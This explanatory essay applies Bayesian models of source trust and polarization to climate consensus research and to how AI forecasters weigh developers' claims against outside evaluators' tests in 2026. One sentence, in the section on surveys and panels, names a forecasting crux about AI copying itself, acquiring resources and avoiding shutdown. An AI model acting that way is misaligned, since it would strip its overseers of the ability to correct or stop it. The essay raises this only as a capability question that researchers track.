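Cook and Lewandowsky stress the American figure of 0.84. They interpret it as an expectation that scientists will collude, or fall into groupthink, and so appear to agree on something false. But that expectation alone would not reverse anyone's belief. Someone who thinks that climate scientists would announce a consensus whatever the facts would put 0.84 in both columns and learn nothing from the announcement. Reversal also requires the 0.04, which means expecting that distrusted scientists would almost never agree that humans were causing warming if it were true. It is hard to see why anyone would expect this. A scientist who exaggerates warming for the sake of grants or politics would be at least as willing to announce it when it was true.

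The 0.04 is also probably the number with the least data behind it. It describes people who distrust climate scientists but accept that humans are causing warming. Cook and Lewandowsky say they didn't expect this combination to matter much, because it is so uncommon. They give no margins of error for any of the fitted probabilities. Most participants scored in the middle on trust and acceptance, so the model estimates what a thoroughly distrustful believer in warming would expect by using answers from people who mostly aren't like that.

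The American backfire depends heavily on this number. Take someone at 0.8 on the model's 0-to-1 scale of free-market support. With the published estimates, their belief in human-caused warming starts at 34% and falls to 31% when they learn of the consensus. If the 0.04 were 0.26, their belief would not change. If it were 0.84, so that distrusted scientists would announce a consensus regardless of the facts, their belief would rise to 40%, because the model gives this person some chance of trusting the scientists. Without margins of error, we can't tell whether the data exclude 0.26.

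So the model shows that a Bayesian could produce the American pattern, but not that distrust caused it. Cook and Lewandowsky also do not settle whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus.

### Later evidence

Cook and Lewandowsky did not find the same backfire in a later study with a third psychologist, Ullrich Ecker, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). They showed a new American sample a news article that gave equal space to mainstream scientists and to those who reject their conclusions. Some participants first read about the 97% agreement. In the final sample of 714, the effect of this consensus text on acceptance of warming did not vary detectably with support for free markets (p = .502). Cook and colleagues acknowledged that this conflicted with the earlier finding. The study was not an exact repeat, since everyone in the comparison had also read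 the misleading article.

One result did resemble the earlier one. The consensus text lowered trust in climate scientists among strong free-market supporters but didn't detectably lower their acceptance of warming. People would respond this way if they thought of unreliable scientists as randomizing sources, since an implausible report from such a source can lower trust without lowering belief.

A second experiment in the same paper resembles the silence test but uses news of disagreement instead of silence. By Cook and Lewandowsky's American estimates, learning that there is no consensus should raise belief in human-caused warming from 34% to 38% for the person at 0.8 on the free-market scale. Cook and colleagues showed some of their 392 participants a text from a petition that claimed there was no consensus and cited 31,000 signatories with science degrees. Strong free-market supporters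 who read it instead accepted human-caused warming less. The test isn't decisive, because these readers may have trusted the signatories and taken their rejection of warming as expert testimony. Still, the people most likely to update in reverse seem to have treated news of disagreement as evidence against human-caused warming.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest international test of consensus messages, with 10,527 participants. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. The climate message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, and belief that humans are causing it by 0.10. It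 raised estimates of the consensus more among people with lower trust in climate scientists, largely because their initial estimates were lower and had more room to rise. Većkalov and colleagues had predicted a larger effect among people with higher trust.

This is good evidence that distrustful people do not ignore what they are told about scientists' opinions. It is weaker evidence against reversal, because Većkalov and colleagues tested whether trust changed the message's effect on perceived consensus, but not on belief in climate change. Someone who thinks scientists collude could accept that 97% of them agree. The researchers also measured trust after the message, which might have altered it. They recruited mainly through social media and personal networks, so 68% of participants had a university degree. Belief could also have fallen in a small group even though the average rose slightly.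 Still, the study makes it unlikely that consensus messages commonly backfire.

Research on other subjects supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan helped make the backfire effect famous with an experiment in which conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he writes that researchers and journalists overgeneralised from such findings, and that corrections typically make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Swire and colleagues found no backfire in either of their experiments on Donald Trump's statements. They also note that the Iraq result, from 2005, did not recur in 2006, when the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate.

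Poor measurement can produce an apparent backfire where there is none. According to *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, answers to a single survey question are often unreliable, and researchers have linked the use of single questions to reports of backfire. This is little concern for Cook and Lewandowsky's result on acceptance of warming, because they averaged answers to five questions. It is more of a concern for their result on perceived consensus, which they measured with one question.

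Few people update in reverse when they read a short message about a public controversy, but doing so can still be rational. Either few readers hold the unusual beliefs that would justify it, or they hold those beliefs but don't draw the conclusions that follow. The medical puzzle suggests that the second explanation is plausible, since people who attempted it often failed to become more certain when the probabilities required it.

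### Distrust or wishful thinking?

Even a well-established backfire effect would not prove that distrust caused it. The usual alternative explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A free-market supporter might reject the consensus because accepting it would strengthen the case for regulation, and complain about the scientists only afterwards.

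In their review *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that the evidence fits two accounts equally well. In one, people resist information that contradicts what they want to believe. In the other, they are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Suppose a conservative reads a climate scientist's report and does not change their mind. Both accounts predict this, and that liberals will respond differently, so researchers cannot tell the accounts apart if they record only people's politics, the message and their opinions afterwards.

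Cook and Lewandowsky's model includes trust, but it still has this problem. Participants reported their trust in the same survey as their climate beliefs, and those in the message group did so after reading the message. Someone who disliked the conclusion could have rated the scientists as less trustworthy for reaching it. The model would fit that person's answers just as well as those of someone who already distrusted the scientists.

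In another explanation, nobody's private beliefs change. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* models people as balancing a wish to express their real views against a wish not to seem extreme. News about what other people think can then push their stated opinions in the opposite direction. The paper lists the free-market backfire among the results such a model might explain.

In a second study, with 1,206 Americans, Gelpí and colleagues varied people's motives while keeping the evidence and its source the same. Participants had to work out the cause of a problem in their home state, such as acid in its lakes, from two conflicting tests. For some of them, one type of cause would raise their tax burden by 5%. These participants saw the problem as more relevant to them, but the tax did not detectably change how they responded to the tests. Models that included motivated reasoning also fitted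 the answers worse than one that assumed people could consider only a few possibilities at once. However, a hypothetical tax is a mild motive compared with a lifelong political identity. Politics did affect people's initial beliefs, with liberals and moderates more inclined to blame human activity for the acid.

A forecaster who distrusted a developer before its latest announcement can still update correctly, but one who decides how far to trust each announcement only after seeing whether they like it is not following Bayes' rule. Asking forecasters to rate the developer's reliability before they know what it has announced would help to separate the two explanations.

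### From climate scientists to AI companies

Judging by the fitted model, a survey of people who distrust AI companies needs to ask two questions. The first is how likely OpenAI would be to publish an impressive result if powerful AI were a long way off, which is the equivalent of the 0.84. The second is how likely OpenAI would be to publish the same result if powerful AI were close. Only a forecaster whose second answer is lower than the first has a reason to update in reverse.

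The climate result itself applies less well to AI developers' reports, because distrusting one firm with a product to sell requires much less far-fetched assumptions than distrusting a scientific consensus. A company can mislead readers with a loss curve just by choosing a flattering test, while a consensus can be false only if thousands of scientists at competing institutions in many countries make the same mistake or join the same deception.

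Consensus also persuades people in a way that a single company's announcement does not. *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a paper on how misinformation affects views of scientific agreement, describes people as using the shortcut that "consensus implies correctness". Similar claims from several companies would support that shortcut only weakly, since the companies share an interest in persuading investors and customers.

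People who distrust a company's motives do not always doubt its facts. Cook and colleagues cite research in which people thought a company with a bad reputation gave to charity out of self-interest. Someone can think this without doubting that the company gave the money. Similarly, a forecaster can think that Anthropic published its loss curve to impress investors and still believe the numbers.

Finally, trust and belief may not be correlated for AI as they are for climate change. Americans who distrust climate scientists mostly doubt human-caused warming too, so Cook and Lewandowsky had little information about people who distrust the scientists but accept that humans cause warming. With AI, someone may distrust the companies building it, expect them to succeed soon, and be alarmed for both reasons. If enough forecasters think this way, a survey could directly measure what they expect a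 distrusted company to announce when powerful AI really is close. The climate data leave the corresponding number very uncertain.

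## How can a developer's claim and a conflicting outside test push two readers apart?

Two sources that disagree can move two readers in opposite directions even if neither reader suspects deceit. In the earlier example, a developer announces that its model can carry out a research project without help. An *outside evaluator*, an organisation other than the developer that tests AI systems or checks a developer's claims, might then report that the model can't. A reader who gives more weight to the developer may become more confident in the claim, while one who gives more weight to the evaluator becomes less confident. Henderson and Gebharter worked out when this happens, using the same model of reliable and randomizing sources in which a single report can never move two readers in opposite directions.

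### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Let d be the probability a reader gives to the developer being reliable, and t the same for the evaluator. With a still the chance that a randomizing source says yes, the developer's announcement has the same likelihood ratio as before:

ratio for the developer's yes = 1 + d / (a(1 − d))

If the claim is true, only a randomizing evaluator would say no, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − t). If the claim is false, a reliable evaluator would say no too, which adds t. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

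ratio for the evaluator's no = 1 / (1 + t / ((1 − a)(1 − t)))

If the two sources' errors are unrelated, the reader can multiply the ratios. The product is above 1, and belief in the claim rises, when

(odds that the developer is reliable) / (odds that the evaluator is reliable) > a / (1 − a)

This condition doesn't include the reader's initial belief in the claim, so two readers who agree on how much to trust each source must move in the same direction, even if one starts at 5% and the other at 95%. General cynicism doesn't affect the direction either. The left-hand side is 1 for someone who gives both sources a 90% chance of being reliable and for someone who gives both 10%, so these two readers can't move in opposite directions.

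Whether a reader becomes more or less confident in the claim depends on how much they trust the developer relative to the evaluator. If a is 0.5, two readers move in opposite directions only if one trusts the developer more and the other trusts the evaluator more. At other values of a, they can do so without ranking the sources in opposite orders. For example, when a is 0.4, a reader who gives the developer 50% and the evaluator 55% still becomes more confident in the claim, because a randomizer says "no" more often than "yes", which makes a "no" slightly weaker evidence.

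### Alice and Bob

In Henderson and Gebharter's example, a is 0.4. In an AI version of the example, Alice thinks the claim is 75% likely and trusts the developer more, while Bob thinks it is 25% likely and trusts the evaluator more. The last two rows of the table swap their starting beliefs but leave their trust unchanged.

| Reader | Trust in developer | Trust in evaluator | Belief at the start | After the developer's claim | After the evaluator's test |
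|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 75% | 93% | 87% |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 47% | 20% |
| Alice, starting lower | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% | 61% | 43% |
| Bob, starting higher | 0.4 | 0.6 | 75% | 89% | 70% |

For Alice the two ratios are 4.75 and 0.47, which multiply to 2.25. For Bob they are 2.67 and 0.29, which multiply to 0.76. Both readers become more confident after the announcement and less confident after the test, so they agree about what each report is evidence for. The announcement slightly narrows the gap between their estimates, from 50 points to 46. The test then widens it to 67 points because it lowers Bob's estimate far more than Alice's.

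If the two readers swapped starting beliefs, the same reports would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 27. If both started at 50%, they would finish at 69% and 43%, so a difference in trust can create a disagreement where there was none.

The effect on timelines is smaller, as it was with a single announcement. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 50% on researcher-level AI arriving by the end of 2029, and the model's success again has a probability of 0.8 if such AI will arrive by then and 0.3 if not. Alice then rises to 59% and Bob falls to 47%.

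The conflict also changes how much Alice and Bob trust each source, because two reliable sources would have agreed. Alice's trust in the evaluator drops from 40% to 7%, while her trust in the developer rises from 60% to 69%. Bob's trust in the developer drops from 40% to 13%, and his trust in the evaluator falls from 60% to 57%. They started 20 percentage points apart on each organisation and are now 56 points apart on the developer and 50 on the evaluator.

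Henderson and Gebharter suggest that even small differences in trust can grow into disagreement about important questions, though not through a single dispute. Suppose two readers both start at 50% on a claim, with a at 0.5. One gives the developer 52% trust and the evaluator 48%, and the other does the reverse. After one dispute, they are only about 5 points apart. After ten disputes about the same claim, each between a new pair of sources, they would stand at 74% and 26%.

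### The limit of one quarter

Henderson and Gebharter also calculated what share of trust combinations produces this result. Each reader's trust can be plotted as a point in a square, with trust in the developer along one side and trust in the evaluator along the other. If a is 0.5, readers in half of the square become more confident and readers in the other half become less confident. Two readers with different starting beliefs move apart in opposite directions only if the one who started more confident gains confidence and the other loses it. This happens in a quarter of the combinations (a half times a half). In another quarter they move towards each other, and in the remaining half they both move in the same direction.

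The share is at most a quarter. Changing a makes the halves unequal, which has little effect on the share when a is 0.4 but cuts it to about 15% when a is 0.9. Lopsided evidence also lowers the share, to about 18% with two favourable reports, one unfavourable report and a at 0.5.

These figures from the model don't estimate what proportion of forecasters will polarize, because they treat every combination of trust as equally likely and unrelated to what people already believe. If everyone who expected AI soon trusted developers more, and everyone who doubted it trusted evaluators more, almost any two people from opposite camps could move apart. Such camps could easily form, because people use claims to judge sources. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants rated sources as more reliable after the sources made claims the participants expected.

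The model assumes that reliability is independent of whether the claim is true, and this matters more here than it did with one report. The assumption fails if a developer is more likely to bluff when its research has stalled. Suppose two readers agree that the developer has a 60% chance of being reliable if its claim is true but only 20% if it is false. One thinks the claim is 90% likely and the other 10%, so their overall trust in the developer is 56% and 24%. If they both give the evaluator 40% and set a at 0.4, they should move in opposite directions according to Henderson and Gebharter's condition. But both become slightly more confident in the claim, reaching 91% and 11%, because they agree about how the developer behaves in each case. So if a survey found that believers trust developers and doubters don't, that alone would be no reason to expect the two groups to polarize.

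The independence assumption can fail for the evaluator too. An evaluator with a week of access is more likely to miss an ability the AI has than to credit it with one it lacks. A reader who expects this kind of error should give a negative result less weight than that assumption implies.

The assumption that developer and evaluator have the same a is the least realistic for AI, since an unreliable company seems much more likely to announce success than an unreliable tester is to confirm it. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) describes such a source better. In this model, an impartial source's accuracy depends on its expertise, while a fully biased source endorses whatever suits its side, true or not. A claim is therefore more persuasive when it goes against the source's bias than when it fits it. Young and de-Wit report that the model predicted people's judgements in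 two studies, although the participants estimated what a fictional character should believe about a government policy.

A biased developer of this kind is still a randomizing source, but with *a* close to 1. If *a* is 0.9 for the developer and stays at 0.4 for the evaluator, Alice rises only to 79% and Bob falls to 14%. Readers can polarize even when they agree on how likely each source is to be reliable. Suppose two readers start at 50%, give both sources a 50% chance of being reliable, and differ only on how often an unreliable developer would boast. The reader who sets the developer's *a* at 0.4 rises to 57%, while the one who sets it at 0.9 falls to 44%.

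### How people respond to conflicting reports

In the best-known experiment on mixed evidence, published in 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters ended up more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Each study moved both groups toward its findings, but by different amounts, as with Alice and Bob. But Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the result, because the experimenters presented both studies in the same way and gave participants no reason to trust one more than the other in advance. Participants rated the studies' quality only after reading the findings.

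In *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024) had 351 British participants read about politicians accused of offences such as tax evasion. In each case, three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three disagreed. The researchers gave the members of one group of three similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while the members of the other group differed greatly from one another in all three respects.

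Agreement among similar people is weaker evidence because they may all be making the same mistake. If three people rely on one newspaper that is wrong 20% of the time, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. If they each read a different newspaper with the same error rate and unrelated errors, they will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. Likewise, a reader who trusts every AI evaluator equally should still give less weight to three evaluators that used the same test questions than if they had used different ones.

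Participants responded as this reasoning suggests. The varied groups shifted their beliefs by 9.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the similar groups by 3.9. Once participants had heard both sides, their belief in the politician's guilt rose by an average of 2.85 points when the similar group defended the politician and fell by an average of 8.00 points when the similar group made the accusation. Individual responses varied widely.

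This is good evidence that people can weigh two conflicting reports differently and move in opposite directions. It doesn't show two groups with established loyalties moving apart, since every participant saw both arrangements. The researchers also described the commentators' similarities immediately before asking for a judgement, whereas readers of AI news would have to notice such similarities themselves. Young and colleagues suggest that differences in how people see the sources might explain why later versions of the death penalty experiment have seldom produced polarization, but this is untested because those experiments didn't measure such differences.

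A follow-up paper, *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025), covers people with established party loyalties. Its studies of 507 people in the UK and 300 in the US found that party supporters saw their own side as more independent than the other, by more than 0.8 standard deviations in each country. Those who saw the largest difference also had the most polarized beliefs, even after the researchers allowed for partisanship and hostility between the parties. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people may call their allies independent because they agree with them.

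Conflict between sources also affects how much people trust them. In *Reasoning about dissent*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2019) told 100 participants that two economists were certain the stock market would crash within six months, and that a third disagreed. The researchers expected the dissent to lower belief in a crash and trust in all three economists. They report that participants revised their beliefs and trust broadly as a Bayesian model predicts.

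When sources conflict, some people rely more on their own opinion. In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information* (2002), the economist Trudy Ann Cameron asked 608 students to forecast their region's average temperature for 2011 to 2020. The students then saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and could revise their own. They gave more weight to their original forecasts the further apart the two outside forecasts were.

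Cameron concluded that the students were not strict Bayesians, but the test used a formula that takes each source's stated uncertainty at face value. Someone unsure whether the sources are reliable has good reason to trust them less when they disagree. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, a reader who trusts both sources equally (a = 0.5) should return exactly to their starting belief. If many forecasters are like this, a dispute between a developer and an evaluator will leave their beliefs unchanged, and only those who clearly favour one source will move apart.

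### Why this requires less than reversal

Bob gives the developer a 40% chance of being reliable and otherwise expects it to report at random, so he doesn't have to become more confident when it announces nothing. Unlike a reader who reverses, he doesn't need to think the developer is more likely to be anti-reliable than reliable.

Bob needs a second source, and the two reports must conflict. If the developer gave its model ten attempts at the project and the evaluator gave it one, both reports could be right, and a reader who noticed this would not have to choose between them. But trusting a company somewhat less than an outside tester is much more common than believing its claims are usually the opposite of the truth.

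Survey researchers could easily mistake Bob for someone who reverses. If they asked him only before the announcement and after the test, they would see his belief fall from 25% to 20% and find that he had a low opinion of the developer. Asking him between the two reports as well would distinguish him from a reverser, because his belief would have risen to 47% after the announcement, while a reverser's would have fallen.

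## Do forecasters of AI progress in fact divide according to whom they trust?

Some forecasters do divide according to whom they trust, but trust explains less of the public disagreement than one might expect. Several well-known sceptics accept the numbers that AI companies publish but dispute what follows from them. One of the writers most willing to believe the companies gives very early dates a lower probability than does a group that discounts the companies' reports. The best sign that trust matters comes from November 2026. Forecasters had been hearing from AI companies for months that research was getting faster, and they changed their estimates sharply after METR reached a similar conclusion.

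### Four ways to treat a developer's report

The case for believing developers is that they can see models and research that nobody else can. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked readers why they had needed METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace, and told them, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Other forecasters use insiders' statements as one kind of evidence among several. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) begins with predictions by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years. It also lists experience at OpenAI among the grounds for its forecast.

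In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued that industry insiders deserve less weight because they have "an incentive to say things that are in their commercial interests" (quoted with approval in Willison 2024). They thought insiders' technical expertise was a weak reason to defer to them, since universities have as much of it. Their example was Ilya Sutskever (reproduced in jsr6720, *AI Hype machine*). He had a reason to talk up ever larger models while he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, and a reason to say that the approach was running out of data once he was at a new company with much less capital. If incentives explain both statements, a reader should discount the pessimistic one too.

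Forecasters who discount a company's claims can still treat them as evidence. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Even so, they thought it would be a mistake to dismiss such demonstrations as puffery, and counted this one as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

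Some critics also discount reports from outside evaluators. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and points out that Anthropic redacted METR's most useful evidence shortly before a share sale that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. But much of the article is about what the measurements mean. Salvaggio accepts that models have improved at tasks with checkable answers, but doubts that the improvement will extend to the judgement that research requires.

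Reversal, in which an announcement makes its own claim seem less likely, is much harder to find. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress AI has since made, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Marcus's response would be reversal only if Schmidt's prediction had made the progress seem less likely to him than before. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*, regard much of what the industry says as hype. Their view does not imply reversal either, because a company that produces hype whatever the facts is a randomizing source.

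A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, comes closer to treating publicity as a bad sign. It argues that driverless-car companies have good publicity up until the day they announce they are shutting down. But that would make good publicity a bad sign only if failing companies published more good news than thriving ones.

The fourth position is that only independently checked results should count. The research group Epoch AI makes widely used tests of its own, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but this does not commit it to ignoring other evidence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are nearer to the fourth position, since they plan regular tests of their own to check claims about AI automating AI research. They want early warnings of AI's potential impacts, but they have not ruled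 out learning from companies too, since Kapoor and Narayanan gave Google's demonstration some weight.

A reader who ignored every company's own reports would still face conflicting evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of METR's own tests of public models, published on 20 November 2026, and its title summarises the finding. In the first test by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents had to design and run their own studies on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and expert reviewers rejected the results. Two readers who ignored every company could therefore disagree about timelines if one thought tasks with clear answers were the better guide and the other thought open-ended tasks were.

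### How one estimate shortened a group's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, after leaving OpenAI. On 10 November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) mainly forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. By November, every member of the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

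The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

A speed-up in AI research matters for timelines because it brings better AI sooner, which can speed up research further. A large speed-up today therefore suggests that this process is further along than forecasters had thought. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

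| Method | Main evidence | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only futures that match a 1.7x speed-up | METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates | A chart from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of measured ability | Staff estimates, taken as accurate | December 2027 |
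| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | No staff estimates for the earlier period | July 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff | Staff estimates | Mid-2028 |

Taking the staff estimates at face value produces some of the latest dates in the table. In the fourth and fifth rows, a reader who doubts that AI was already helping much a year ago gets a date five months earlier, because going from little help then to a great deal now implies steeper growth. Distrust would move this reader towards an earlier forecast, even if they accept what the staff say about the present.

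The agreement between methods is also weaker support than it looks, because METR's estimate and the automation chart both depend heavily on Anthropic's internal records. An error in how the company measures progress could affect several rows at once.

### Discounting the level but keeping the trend

The group's August forecasts contain an unusually explicit example of discounting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone, an "Automated Coder" that a company would choose over its human software engineers. One of their methods used *uplift*, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own uplift at 4x. Kokotajlo used 2x, partly because a METR study had measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought these figures were too low.

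Staff estimates had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Kokotajlo trusted this growth more than the level of the estimates, because a constant exaggeration doesn't change the growth rate. If staff always report three times the true gain, the gain still doubles as quickly as they say. The trend would be misleading only if the exaggeration increased over time. Kokotajlo still assumed slower growth than the surveys implied, with the gain doubling every five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

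The method assumes that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20x:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

With Kokotajlo's figures, this gives 21 months, or May 2028. Accepting the staff's 4x in full, rather than discounting it as Kokotajlo does, would bring the date forward by only eight months, to about September 2027. Using METR's lowest measurement would push it back by almost two years, to spring 2030.

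The staff's later estimates also influenced the reaction to METR's report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Progress also depends on computing power, so research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Since discovering better methods takes computing power as well as labour, labour would need to speed up by roughly the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raised the figure to about 10x because good ideas get harder to find, and noted that this was close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

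This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on accepting what the staff reported. In August Kokotajlo counted only a third of the gain that staff reported. The same discount would reduce 12x to 4.7x, which is near the bottom of Cotra's first range and well below 10x.

### Giving the estimate half the weight

METR's estimate is uncertain even for readers who trust everyone involved. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the true figure is 1.4x and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.3 rather than 1.7.

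A reader may also doubt Anthropic's data, or METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic redacted. Suppose a reader who fully trusts the estimate gives it a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a speed-up of at least 1.7. A reader who gives the estimate half as much weight halves the logarithm of that ratio, which reduces the ratio to 10. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is that large, and a 25% chance if not. These numbers are invented, except for the 4%, which is the upper limit from the group's August model.

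| Weight on METR's estimate | Chance of arrival by end of 2027, if the speed-up seemed 4% likely beforehand | The same, if it seemed 30% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 61% | 69% |
| Half | 38% | 61% |
| None | 27% | 39% |

Halving the weight changes the forecast of a reader who shared the August model from "probably in 2027" to "probably later", but makes much less difference for a reader who already found a large speed-up plausible. This helps to explain why Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less excited than others by METR's finding, which he considered consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying.

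The reaction to METR's report is also a rough natural experiment. Cotra notes that in the same week, Anthropic had told investors it might "imminently" cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as before. Yet Lifland and colleagues named METR's report, not Anthropic's filing, as their biggest reason for changing their minds. They may have trusted METR more, but METR also supplied a figure for current progress and an estimate of AI's share in it, while Anthropic's statement was vague and about the near future. Readers could reasonably have learned more from METR even if they trusted both equally.

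### What surveys and panels show

The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more systematically, through an adversarial collaboration on AI risk between people worried about AI and sceptics. It looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change the participants' estimates. A leading crux was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This suggests that an evaluator's finding could influence people on both sides. But the collaboration concerned the risk of catastrophe rather than when advanced AI will arrive, and the crux does not show how participants would treat the same finding from a developer.

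The institute's later panel, LEAP, regularly asks experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and members of the public for predictions about AI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the panel's experts considered the rapid progress technology leaders were promising much less likely than not.

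In October 2026, Todd, a member of the panel, compared forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

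These differences fit the idea that distrust of developers made outsiders too cautious, but they do not test it, because company leaders and superforecasters also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. A direct test would require a survey that records both each person's trust in developers and their timeline. The LEAP comparisons group people by occupation instead.

Todd's own errors had little to do with distrust. Readers had accused Todd of accepting AI executives' hype, yet Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% that September. Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of the forecasts split the difference between the faster and slower trends. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard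 as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers with that much technical knowledge could make such an error without distrusting anyone.

### Other reasons forecasters divide

Forecasters may divide more over how AI progresses than over whom they trust. In September 2026, Narayanan thanked Anthropic for its transparency in publishing a chart of automated research tasks. Narayanan raised no doubts about the data, but objected that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress. Companies that now use AI to write almost all their code ship software only moderately faster and still need people to do the work between tasks. Narayanan expects the same in AI research, even if AI eventually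 performs every task that someone can specify.

By contrast, Lifland and colleagues extended the same chart and got a date in late 2027. A perfect audit of Anthropic's figures would do little to settle this disagreement, because both sides already use them. Kapoor and colleagues say that their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of self-improving AI. The dispute is also older than the chart. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether AI has to learn from real-world failures, which would slow it down however quickly laboratories worked.

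People who trust the same sources can also disagree. In August the three members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, although they worked together and had the same evidence. Mowshowitz trusts developers' statements more readily than they do, but his probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027, slightly under 50%, is lower than theirs. If trust alone determined timelines, his probability should be higher.

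Trust may also be a result of belief. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work at an AI company, where they gain like-minded colleagues and information that outsiders lack. Kokotajlo's career shows that the belief can come first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, his forecast of AI progress. If many employees have a similar history, they will have shorter timelines than outsiders even if working at the companies changes nobody's mind.

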